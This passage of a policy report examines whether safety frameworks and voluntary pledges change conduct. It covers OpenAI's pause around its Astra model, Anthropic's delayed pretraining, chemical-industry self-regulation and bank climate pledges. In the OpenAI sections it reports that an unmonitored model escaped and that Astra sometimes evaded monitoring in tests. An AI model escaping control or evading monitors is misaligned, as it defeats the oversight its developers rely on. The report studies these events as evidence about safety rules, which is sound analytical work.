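| Legal exposure | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 20% |

The products add up to 37.5 percent, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The result depends heavily on the 10 percent in the first row. That figure could be higher, because OpenAI's staff may have expected the finding about Astra before they made it, and the framework tells them to prepare early. Raising it to 40 percent would give 22 percent for the framework and 44 percent for the incident. But 10 percent seems closer to the truth, because OpenAI said on 7 August that the decisive test results came from "the past few days".

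OpenAI's treatment of its other models provides a second test. After the incident, OpenAI required new monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol were trained or tested with tools, although it rated Sol only High. After 7 August it went further for Astra, monitoring the model whenever it used tools for any purpose. The Critical finding cannot explain the measures that also covered Sol, so the framework's visible effect is at most the extra protection for Astra. Even that may not be due to the framework, because a company might guard its most capable model more closely without one.

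Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in July OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said they had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI responded to the incident by widening its monitoring within weeks, but the framework's disputed clause on misalignment safeguards had not led it to monitor this model beforehand.

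OpenAI's stated reasons are mixed. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused training after the incident to make its training systems more secure, which agrees with Altman's remark. *Path to Astra* and Altman's remark deserve more weight because a company would normally rather credit its own foresight than admit that a security failure forced it to stop.

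Government pressure is harder to assess. OpenAI had good reason to worry about it. Parekh's (2026) *'All Together Now' in AI* recounts that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. In the week of the August announcement, officials briefed selected companies on a planned system for evaluating models before release. However, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay. That counts against a direct order, but both sides would have reasons to call an arrangement voluntary. A stronger objection to this explanation is that the planned federal system concerned releases, whereas OpenAI mostly paused training inside the company. Government pressure would therefore explain the conditions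 of Astra's release better than the training pause.

Legal exposure rose at the moment of the incident, so timing can't separate the two explanations. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, but these came in November, so only the fear of them could have influenced a decision in July. California's SB 53 gave OpenAI some reason to follow its published rules, though the document it had designated under the law contained no promise to halt. The public announcements also fit the legal explanation slightly less well, because a company trying mainly to limit its liability would hesitate to publish that its next model might be exceptionally dangerous, unless its lawyers thought concealing it would be worse.

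The summer's decisions probably had different causes:

| What OpenAI did | When | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research work with code and internet tools | Right after the incident | The incident |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Begun by 30 July | The incident |
| Paused Astra work below the new security standard and monitored all its tool use | From 7 August | The framework, drawing on lessons from the incident |
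| Held back its largest training run | Until 28 August | The incident or the framework; the public record cannot separate them |
| Limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities | From 3 September | The framework, government pressure and legal exposure all fit |

The incident and the promise to halt may also each have been enough to keep the large run on hold. If the incident would have done so until 28 August anyway, the promise was slack: OpenAI's actions matched it, but it changed nothing in those weeks. The framework may still have influenced what the company told the public, since without a defined Critical level OpenAI would have had no finding to announce on 7 August.

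### How far the pause matched the text

OpenAI's conduct matched several parts of its framework. It began to strengthen safeguards before it had a firm finding, and it applied them inside the company as well as to the released product. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), these included stricter isolation of the model, encryption of saved versions and an alignment test that Astra had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI also disclosed results that weakened its own case. When tests pushed Astra to evade monitoring, one of the main safeguards, it sometimes could. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and the framework left that judgement to the company.

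OpenAI's pause was narrower than the ordinary meaning of "halt further development". For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on certain models, but it did not stop all work on them. After 7 August it paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new requirements, and on 18 August it confirmed that some Astra training was continuing because that training met the requirements. If the inability to rule out Critical capability was enough to trigger the clause, and if "development" includes training, OpenAI should have stopped all Astra training until it had specified a Critical standard.

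OpenAI could answer in two ways. It could say that its new requirements were the standard, so work that met them could continue. Outsiders cannot check this, because the company started to define the requirements in July and August but did not publish a complete standard before the smaller training runs resumed. OpenAI could also say that the clause applied only from the formal finding on 1 September. In that case the framework never required a halt, because the company considered its safeguards sufficient by then. On that reading, OpenAI did not breach the framework, but the pause is also no evidence that the halt clause binds.

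OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. If a company can finish its safeguards before it makes the finding that requires them, it may never have to stop because of the finding. The order here might only reflect how long the tests took, and OpenAI's early warning on 7 August makes deliberate delay less likely.

Four kinds of record would settle most of the remaining questions:

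1. The order that began the July pause, with its date and stated grounds. A reference to a forecast that Astra would reach Critical would support the framework; a reference only to the break-in would support the incident.
2. The Safety Advisory Group's reports on Astra. The framework says that OpenAI will document the group's decisions and reasoning.
3. Astra's release schedule from before the incident. If OpenAI had always planned to release the model in early September, the pause cost that model no time on the market.
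4. Messages between OpenAI and federal officials, and between its managers and its lawyers, from the second half of July.

A future case could be informative even without these records. If another OpenAI model reaches the Critical threshold and the company stops training it when nothing has recently gone wrong, the decision can't be explained as a reaction to an incident. The test will be weaker if the rewritten framework no longer contains the promise to halt.

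### What the pause cost

When a company gives up money or time, that is stronger evidence that its rule binds only if the rule caused the loss. OpenAI wrote that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Because OpenAI would have had to secure its systems after the break-in anyway, most of this spending and delay is weak evidence about the framework, and only the amount added by treating Astra as Critical counts.

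The only precise figure is for monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). OpenAI does not monitor everything its computers do, so Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" is too high. If monitored inference took a hypothetical 30 percent of the company's computing power, monitoring would take another 6 percent. Much of the monitoring also covers Sol, so only part of that computing power is due to the Critical finding.

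The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. The largest run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not necessarily postpone the September release. The cost may come months later, if a successor is released after a rival's. To estimate it, an outsider would need the planned release dates for those later models and a rough value for each week of delay.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

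Anthropic made a comparable sacrifice that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay ran from November to January and gave Anthropic time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei said it did not follow any incident, or any credible concern that one had occurred.

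Anthropic had disclosed much of this before the essay. On 19 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the company's stock market prospectus described delaying frontier training by more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so this disclosure is harder to dismiss as publicity than a chief executive's essay.

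No published rule seems to have required the delay. Anthropic had announced on 10 November that it met the threshold for automated research, but meeting that threshold did not call for a pause under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest relevant text. Stronger protection against theft of the weights was still only a recommendation to the industry.

The policy could still require a delay if Anthropic had a clear lead, but Amodei's own account makes such a lead hard to claim. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He called Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral", and the policy's published text supports that description.

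The policy may have influenced the delay without requiring it. Anthropic delayed the run in the same month that it announced the threshold, and one purpose of the delay, protecting the weights, is central to the policy's recommendations. A simpler explanation is that Amodei had changed his mind about how fast companies should improve their models. In September, he had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that they must slow down. The essay shows that he believed this before the delay was announced, but not whether the policy helped to produce the belief.

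A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining another model and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. If so, the company lost nothing by the delay, as with the eight-week wait for model A. The training schedule from before the decision, or records of what the computers did in November and December, would show whether this is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, allows that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a real short-term cost, but warns that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

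If the delay was real, it shows that Anthropic would accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, but not that a rule made it do so. It also weakens the case that OpenAI paused because of its framework, since Anthropic delayed when it no longer had a promise to pause. The comparison is rough, because the two companies have different leaders and only OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face incident.

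Outsiders cannot rely on voluntary delays as they could on a binding rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions". Amodei now wants some of that predictability to come from the law. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for blocking the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which is close to what Anthropic used to promise on its own.

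### Cost to the company and effect on risk

Amodei described the six-week delay as "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thought it would make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. Its model estimated a median effect of 2 to 3 days, which the group's members thought was slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

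Both judgements can be right because they concern different things. In the notation used earlier, suppose a company would have chosen plan *x*₀ without the delay and chose *x*₁ instead. The cost to the company is the profit it gave up, π(*x*₀) − π(*x*₁). The effect on risk is *r*(*x*₀) − *r*(*x*₁), which need not be similar in size. A six-week delay can lose a company customers and its position among competitors while having little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, because its researchers continue other work in the meantime and its competitors continue theirs. Encrypting a model's weights, by contrast, may cost much less than a delay yet prevent dangerous people from getting the model through theft.

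The forecast of 2 to 3 days covers only when dangerous capabilities will arrive, but risk also depends on how well protected the models are when they do. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk considerably without changing that date. Even a long delay would mostly have postponed the same danger if the company learned and built nothing during it.

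A rule can bind a company without making anyone safer, for example by forcing it to spend a fortune on useless paperwork. The cost helps to show that the company is doing something it would otherwise avoid, but it has to be a net cost, and a visible sacrifice can bring benefits in reputation, recruitment or investment. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

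The same essay contained a less prominent promise that may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The AI Futures Project estimated that such a waiting period, if the company kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Lifland considers this more useful than the longer, one-time delay in pretraining, because the waiting period applies to each new model. The waiting period is also easier to test. For each model, an outsider would need only the date it was ready, the date Anthropic's researchers first used it to improve its successors, and evidence that they had wanted to start sooner.

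## Comparing members with non-members in the chemical industry

A case study can reconstruct what a company did, but people can still dispute what it would have done without its rule. When only some companies in an industry adopt a rule, researchers can estimate this by looking at the companies that didn't. They have done so mainly in the American chemical industry, where only some manufacturers belong to the voluntary programme, Responsible Care, but federal law requires both members and non-members to report their pollution.

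### A code without emission limits

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Its main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, which members ratified in October 1989. Joining the association was voluntary, but all members had to adopt the programme.

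*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run certain programmes and employ certain specialists, but set no emission levels. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when the paper was written the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

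Such a programme could still work. Executives might be ashamed to report poor results to their peers, and careful companies could teach others what they knew. But a heavy polluter could also join to hide among cleaner companies, and a member could make less effort once the programme had quietened its critics.

### Who joined, and why two models disagreed

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register of the toxic chemicals that factories release each year. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

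The 130 companies in Responsible Care in 1990 were larger than non-members, concentrated more on chemicals and were better known, which the researchers measured by asking business students which companies they recognised. They also polluted more than similar companies in the same branch of the industry, and tended to work in dirtier branches. A simple comparison of pollution levels would therefore make the programme look harmful even if it had no effect. The selection effect was the opposite for Article VIII, because most of the states that accepted it had removed their restrictions before signing.

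King and Lenox instead compared how fast companies improved between 1990 and 1996. In one model, they compared all members with all non-members, adjusting for measured differences such as size and current emissions. Members improved by 0.045 units a year less than non-members, on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The 95 percent confidence interval for this difference was 0.018 to 0.072.

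The other model used *fixed effects*, which give each company its own baseline and so remove any lasting differences between companies, even unmeasured ones. In this model, members improved 0.070 units more slowly than non-members, but the interval ran from 0.148 slower to 0.008 faster, so the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The estimate got larger but much less certain. A company that belonged throughout the period has no years outside the programme to compare with its years inside. The fixed-effects model could therefore estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left, and total membership grew only from 130 to 160. The model removes a source of bias but discards most of the information. King and Lenox rightly concluded that they had no evidence of a benefit and only weak evidence of harm.

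### Pressure on a company's other plants

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for a way to correct for selection without relying on the few companies that joined or left. They also distrusted some of the earlier data. King and Lenox had estimated the size of factories in past years partly from the change in output that each factory reported, and a factory whose output fell by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

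Their solution was an *instrumental variable*, a factor that affects the outcome only by affecting whether a company joins the scheme. Suppose local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow must now do some of what Responsible Care asks anyway, so joining costs it less. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member plant, although nobody has pressed Dow to clean that one up. Any resulting change in the Louisiana plant's emissions should then come from membership.

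The simplest version of the calculation divides one difference by another:

effect of membership = (*y*₁ − *y*₀) / (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Here *y*₁ and *m*₁ are the average emissions and the share of member plants where a company's other plants face strong pressure, and *y*₀ and *m*₀ are the same figures where they face weak pressure. In an invented example, members own 60 percent of the plants in the strong-pressure group and 40 percent in the weak-pressure group. Average emissions per plant, counting members and non-members, are 103 tonnes in the first group and 100 tonnes in the second. Membership then adds (103 − 100) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 15 tonnes per plant.

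The division also magnifies errors. If pressure in New Jersey raised Louisiana's emissions by 1 tonne through some other route, for example because Dow moved dirty production there, the estimate would be 5 tonnes too high. If Dow developed a cleaner process for New Jersey and then installed it in Louisiana, the estimate would be too low. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to assume that cleaner technology did not spread between a company's plants. They used several instruments, including the neighbourhoods of the company's other plants and the share of those plants' pollution that came under strict federal standards. For companies with only one plant, they relied on factors such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. Statistical tests found no conflict between the instruments, but these tests can miss a fault that all the instruments share.

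The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of reductions.

An earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, reported a much weaker result. Its main estimate was a 5 percent increase in pollution per employee, with a 95 percent interval from a 2 percent decrease to a 12 percent increase. Increases of 7 to 9 percent appeared only in models that estimated separate effects for different blocks of years, and these were significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

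The final version put the increase in pollution intensity at 15.1 percent, which is outside the draft's interval. A confidence interval allows for chance in the sample, but not for the researchers' choice of plants, instruments or model, and here those choices mattered more. The figure of 15.9 percent is therefore not robust. Both versions still indicate that membership did not reduce average pollution, a fairly robust finding that King and Lenox also reached using a different method.

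The draft also shows how much selection can distort a comparison. Members appeared to pollute roughly a quarter more per employee than similar non-members when the analysis left out the instruments, but only 5 percent more in the main estimate, which included them.

### Fewer accidents in the same programme

The same two economists found a very different result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital, according to their slides for the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

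Member plants had more of these accidents than non-member plants, 1.59 against 1.12 a year per 100 plants, so the finding that membership made them safer depends entirely on the correction for selection. The instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of "hazardous air pollutants", which federal law already required companies to control strictly. A company with a high share could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, but the equipment that removes these pollutants from waste gas does not prevent falls or explosions.

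The size of the estimated reduction is not credible. The data contained only 304 accidents, and the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimates are also inconsistent. For accidents that involved process safety or the programme's codes, the estimated reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants, almost twice the reduction for accidents of all kinds. The model implies that, without the programme, members would have had more of these accidents (6.70 per 100 plants) than accidents in total (4.31).

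Finger and Gamper-Rabindran got a more plausible figure with a separate method, *propensity score matching*, which pairs each member plant with a non-member plant whose measured characteristics made it about equally likely to be in the programme. They estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a reduction of about 30 percent given the members' actual rate of 1.59. Matching can't account for unmeasured differences, but if the more accident-prone companies joined, as the raw rates suggest, the true benefit could be larger.

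Later work raises a doubt about the instrument. In the supplement to their study of 1996 to 2010, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) found that companies with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were less likely to be members, whereas Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had found them more likely. The studies cover different periods and include different other variables, so both results may be right. But the explanation for why the instrument affects joining is less convincing if the relationship can reverse.

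### Why accidents might fall when pollution does not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to what each goal costs a company. Closer attention from managers can prevent accidents fairly cheaply, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. Reducing toxic emissions often takes new equipment, and the company may get nothing back if the law doesn't restrict the chemicals. Responsible Care consisted of management practices and reports signed by chief executives, so it was better suited to directing attention than to making companies spend money. On this account, the programme bound companies where compliance was cheap or even profitable. The shadow-price model can't represent compliance that raises profits, because it assumes that managers have already found their most profitable plan.

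Alternatively, members may have taken the safety codes more seriously because the programme was a response to Bhopal. If so, the effect should have been strongest in the early years. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) applied a similar model to 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. That result is consistent with the programme losing its urgency, but also with non-members catching up.

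Lighter regulation is a poorer explanation for the pollution result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggested that regulators might watch members less closely, which would let them pollute more. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) found that members received fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. But these were workplace safety inspections, so lighter inspection should have led to more accidents among members, who in fact had fewer. Lighter regulation could explain the pollution result only if environmental inspections were also lighter, which Li and Khanna did not examine.

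Some of the contrast may arise because the pollution and accident studies used different instruments and statistical models. Serious accidents are also so rare that a few dozen can change the result. The cost explanation fits the design of the programme best, but it would be stronger if the same method produced both results for the same plants.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen 2 percent since 2017, while the number of plants reporting them had risen 14 percent. The 2025 edition reported a fall of 6 percent since 2017. Neither edition's figures show the effect of Responsible Care, because new technology, new laws and changes in demand also affect emissions.

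*Difference-in-differences* deals with such influences by subtracting the change among non-members from the change among members:

effect = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) − (*N*₁ − *N*₀)

*M*₀ and *M*₁ are the members' average emissions before and after a rule takes effect, and *N*₀ and *N*₁ are the non-members'. Here is an invented example:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 200 tonnes | 160 tonnes | −40 tonnes |
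| Non-members | 100 tonnes | 80 tonnes | −20 tonnes |

The estimated effect is −40 − (−20) = −20 tonnes per plant. Lasting differences between the groups cancel out, so it doesn't matter that members were dirtier from the start. The method assumes that, without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts before the rule.

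"The same amount" can also mean either the same number of tonnes or the same percentage. In the example, members cut 20 tonnes more than non-members, but both groups cut their emissions by 20 percent. If members would have made the same percentage cut as non-members without the rule, the rule had no effect. The choice between tonnes and percentages can decide the result when two groups start at very different levels.

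King and Lenox had already compared how members and non-members changed when Responsible Care began. After 1990 non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points, and members' by only 1.7. The difference of 9.1 points counts against the programme, but King and Lenox suggested that it may have led non-members to improve more than members by drawing critics' attention to companies that had not joined. If so, non-members' results don't show what would have happened without the programme, and comparing the two groups would find no effect from a rule that improved everyone's conduct equally.

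### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox concluded that a programme like this probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". They cited the nuclear power industry's own safety institute as a success. It had twice given the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry adopted part of this idea. It added voluntary peer review in 1996, and in 2002 the association decided to require independent certification. According to Quality Digest, one reason for the change was that 87 percent of the programme had gone beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 percent did by 2002. Much of Responsible Care no longer added a constraint, because the law already required companies to do the same things.

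Certification began in 2005, and every member had to get certified by the end of 2007 and renew its certification every three years. As Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explain in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants to check that it has a system for setting and pursuing its goals. The standard does not set limits on emissions.

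*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010. It found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions.

In the 2013 draft of the study, which covered 935 plants, the result depended on whether changes in emissions were measured in pounds or proportionally. The average member plant emitted 96,000 pounds a year more than the average non-member plant before certification and 38,000 pounds more afterwards, an apparent reduction of 58,000 pounds that was significant at the 1 percent level. In proportional terms, however, members' emissions fell slightly less than non-members'. With controls for each plant and year, the reduction shrank to about 28,000 pounds and was significant only at the 10 percent level, and there was still no significant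 proportional effect.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found a similar result for accidents. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, they studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found that certification had no significant average effect.

### What a null result can rule out

A result that is not statistically significant is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one. The confidence interval shows which effects the data can exclude.

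For emissions, the proportional model in the 2013 draft gives an interval from a reduction of about 12 percent to an increase of about 25 percent. If the model is right, certification could have cut members' emissions by 10 percent, but probably not by 20 percent.

The accident data rule out much less. The 2014 draft by Li and colleagues covered 1,460 plants but only 150 accidents in sixteen years. It estimated that certification increased accidents by 0.09 a year per 100 plants, with an interval from 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Member plants had about 0.81 accidents a year per 100 plants, so certification could have halved the rate or raised it by three quarters. The researchers would have needed roughly three and a half times as much data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving.

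The timing may also have hidden an effect. Both drafts treat every member as certified from 2005, but some companies did not finish until 2007. Others may have started preparing as soon as the association announced the requirement in 2002. An average over six years can also hide a slow improvement. In the proportional model, members' emissions in 2009 and 2010 were about 20 percent lower, relative to non-members', than in 2005. Certification may have gradually reduced members' emissions, or the recession after 2008 may have affected the two groups differently.

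Certification might have worked by driving careless companies out of the association, but these studies would not have detected that. The accident study dropped companies that left between 2001 and 2005, and the emissions study kept only plants that stayed in one group throughout.

Even a precise estimate of zero effect would apply only to this kind of certification, in which auditors checked management systems in a programme that set no emission limits. The result is weak evidence about the effect of inspectors who measure outcomes and can penalise a company for exceeding a limit.

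### The data these studies needed

All of this research relied on data that the companies had not collected to judge their programme. The Toxics Release Inventory began in 1987, before Responsible Care, and covers members and non-members under the same legal definitions. Companies still report their own figures, and King and Lenox acknowledged that members might appear to pollute more simply because they report more carefully. A register that only members had to fill in would have been far less useful, because researchers could not have used non-members to estimate how members would have performed without the programme.

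The industry also had many plants, whose owners faced the same national laws but made different choices about joining. However, companies joined or left too rarely for a precise fixed-effects estimate, and there were too few accidents for a precise study of certification. The rule changes of 1989 and 2005 had known dates, so researchers could separate the years before from the years after, as a difference-in-differences comparison requires.

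Researchers also had to know which companies were members. The association supplied its membership lists for the early years, but Li and colleagues report that it later refused, despite repeated calls and emails. They had to assume that companies listed in both 2001 and 2005 had stayed in the programme from 2002 to 2004.

The closest AI equivalent of an emissions inventory is the set of incident reports that developers file under California's SB 53, but these reports are exempt from public records requests. A usable inventory would have to be open to researchers, count the same kinds of incident at every developer, whether or not it has a safety framework, and begin before the rule under study takes effect.

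## Comparing pledges with conduct in finance, and the problem of few AI developers

The chemical studies relied on emissions data that factories reported themselves. In finance, researchers can often see which bank lent to which company, or which shares a fund held. If a bank promises to stop financing pollution, they can check its loans against that promise and compare them with the loans of banks that made no such promise.

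### Net zero banks and their loans

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in April 2021, pledged to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. They had 18 months to set targets for 2030 or sooner in polluting sectors such as oil and gas or steel. A bank could meet its targets by lending less to polluters or by persuading them to pollute less.

Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, tested for both, mainly with the European Central Bank's register of company loans. Of the 331 banking groups in the register, 34 had joined the alliance. These members had average assets of €446 billion, against €30 billion for the others. Before the alliance existed, they devoted an average of 1.39 percent of their worldwide lending to mining, including oil, gas and coal, against 0.47 percent for the others. As in the chemical industry, the companies more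 involved in pollution were more likely to join.

The researchers therefore used a *triple difference*, which adds a third comparison to difference-in-differences. They compared lending before and after a bank joined, at members and non-members, in sectors the bank had targeted and sectors it had not. In this invented example, the figures are changes in lending:

| | Targeted sectors | Other sectors | Gap |
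|---|---|---|---|
| Members | −10% | −4% | −6 points |
| Non-members | −9% | −3% | −6 points |

The estimated effect of the pledge is −6 − (−6) = 0. A member could truthfully announce that it had cut lending to polluters by 10 percent, even though banks without a pledge had shifted their lending just as much. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that banks with a pledge reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted, but by no more than banks without one.

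Lending can also fall because companies want to borrow less, so in their strictest test Sastry and colleagues compared how much members and non-members lent to the same company in the same year, using only companies that borrowed from at least two banks. Members' lending to targeted sectors rose by about 1 percent relative to non-members', with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 3 percent cut to a 5 percent increase. Members also did not charge these borrowers noticeably higher interest.

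The result for mining is less certain. The same strict test gives an interval from a 13 percent cut to a 12 percent increase, so it could have missed a sizable cut in lending. A separate analysis of banks' worldwide lending rules out a relative cut of more than 4 percent, but it uses totals for whole sectors and cannot compare loans to the same borrower.

To find out whether banks had influenced their borrowers, the researchers checked which companies had set an independently approved emissions target. Companies whose main bank had joined the alliance were no more likely to set one. Among 844 companies with official emissions figures, emissions at those borrowing mainly from members fell by about 1 percent relative to the rest, with an interval from a 7 percent fall to a 5 percent rise. The researchers claim to rule out even moderate effects. That is fair for lending to the targeted sectors,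 but the interval for emissions includes a 7 percent cut, which would be a substantial success within a few years.

The lending data end in 2023, when ten of the 34 members had not yet set a target, so some banks may have planned to act later. Members benefited sooner, as their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which many investors use to choose shares, rose by more than half a grade after the alliance began.

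### What a loan register adds to a company's own report

The European register, like the Toxics Release Inventory, covers both members and non-members, whereas a bank's sustainability report covers only that bank, in categories it has chosen. The register's records start in September 2018, well before the alliance formed. A euro-area bank must report its loans to any euro-area company that owes it more than €25,000 in total, including the amounts and interest rates, so researchers can see whether a company that lost credit from one bank got it from another.

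Many earlier studies used only *syndicated* loans, which several banks make together. These loans are easier to find in commercial databases but account for less than 15 percent of the banks' portfolios. A bank could reduce its syndicated lending to polluters while increasing its ordinary lending to them, and this would look like progress in a study of syndicated loans.

The register still can't show what bankers said to borrowers in private, what borrowers spent the money on, or whether the alliance also changed the behaviour of non-members.

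### Coal policies that did change lending

Some banks have made a narrower promise, to limit or end their financing of coal. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) scored the strength of these policies and found that banks with stronger ones lent significantly less to the same coal company in the same year than banks with weak policies or none.

They also measured how exposed each coal company was to its banks' policies. In simplified form:

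exposure = Σ (share of past borrowing from each bank × strength of that bank's policy)

A company that used to get half its loans from a bank with a policy strength of 0.8 and half from a bank with no policy has an exposure of 0.4. Because the borrowing shares date from before the policies, a company could not lower its exposure by changing banks. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure reduced a company's yearly debt issuance by 20 percent. Exposed companies were also more likely to close coal power plants. The draft of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that the policies had prevented one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions. The published version lowered the estimate to 0.62 gigatons.

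Coal was a favourable case because mines and power plants need a lot of borrowed money, and the banks that adopted policies had provided 60 percent of the industry's debt, so replacement lenders were hard to find. Green and Vallee conclude that such commitments need to be precise, verifiable and based on a clear economic mechanism.

A precise policy can still fail to change conduct. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied bank policies against mountaintop removal, a destructive method of coal mining, and found no meaningful change in average lending or mining. Larger banks, banks under media pressure and banks operating in the affected states were more likely to cut this lending, which suggests that outside scrutiny mattered.

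The coal results leave some doubt about whether the policies constrained the banks. Earlier trends in a bank's coal lending did not predict its policy, which counts against the idea that banks were merely announcing a withdrawal already under way. But a bank that had just decided to leave coal might write a strong policy to announce the decision, and the policy would then predict the bank's conduct without having caused it.

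### The Equator Principles

The Equator Principles, which a group of banks introduced in 2003, set out how to assess and manage environmental and social risks in large projects such as dams and pipelines. In *The Economic Consequences of Firms’ Commitment to ESG Practices*, Amiram, Gavious and colleagues examined four of the largest American banks, which adopted the principles in different years: Citi in 2003, Bank of America in 2004, Wells Fargo in 2005 and J.P. Morgan in 2006. They compared each bank's loans before and after adoption with those of banks that adopted the principles later or never did.

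After the banks adopted the principles, their loan contracts contained more environmental *covenants*, conditions that a borrower must meet to keep a loan. Different covenants required borrowers to report on their environmental performance, get an independent audit or clean up pollution. Loans with such covenants were more likely to end early or be renegotiated, which suggests that the banks enforced the covenants. Borrowers paid lower interest margins, and their environmental performance improved. Margins were also lower for companies that had borrowed from the same bank before it adopted the principles, so the arrival of cleaner customers does not explain the difference.

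These were ordinary company loans, although the principles were written for project finance. The banks had hired and trained environmental specialists, and they applied the same checks more widely. A clause-by-clause comparison with the principles would have missed this effect.

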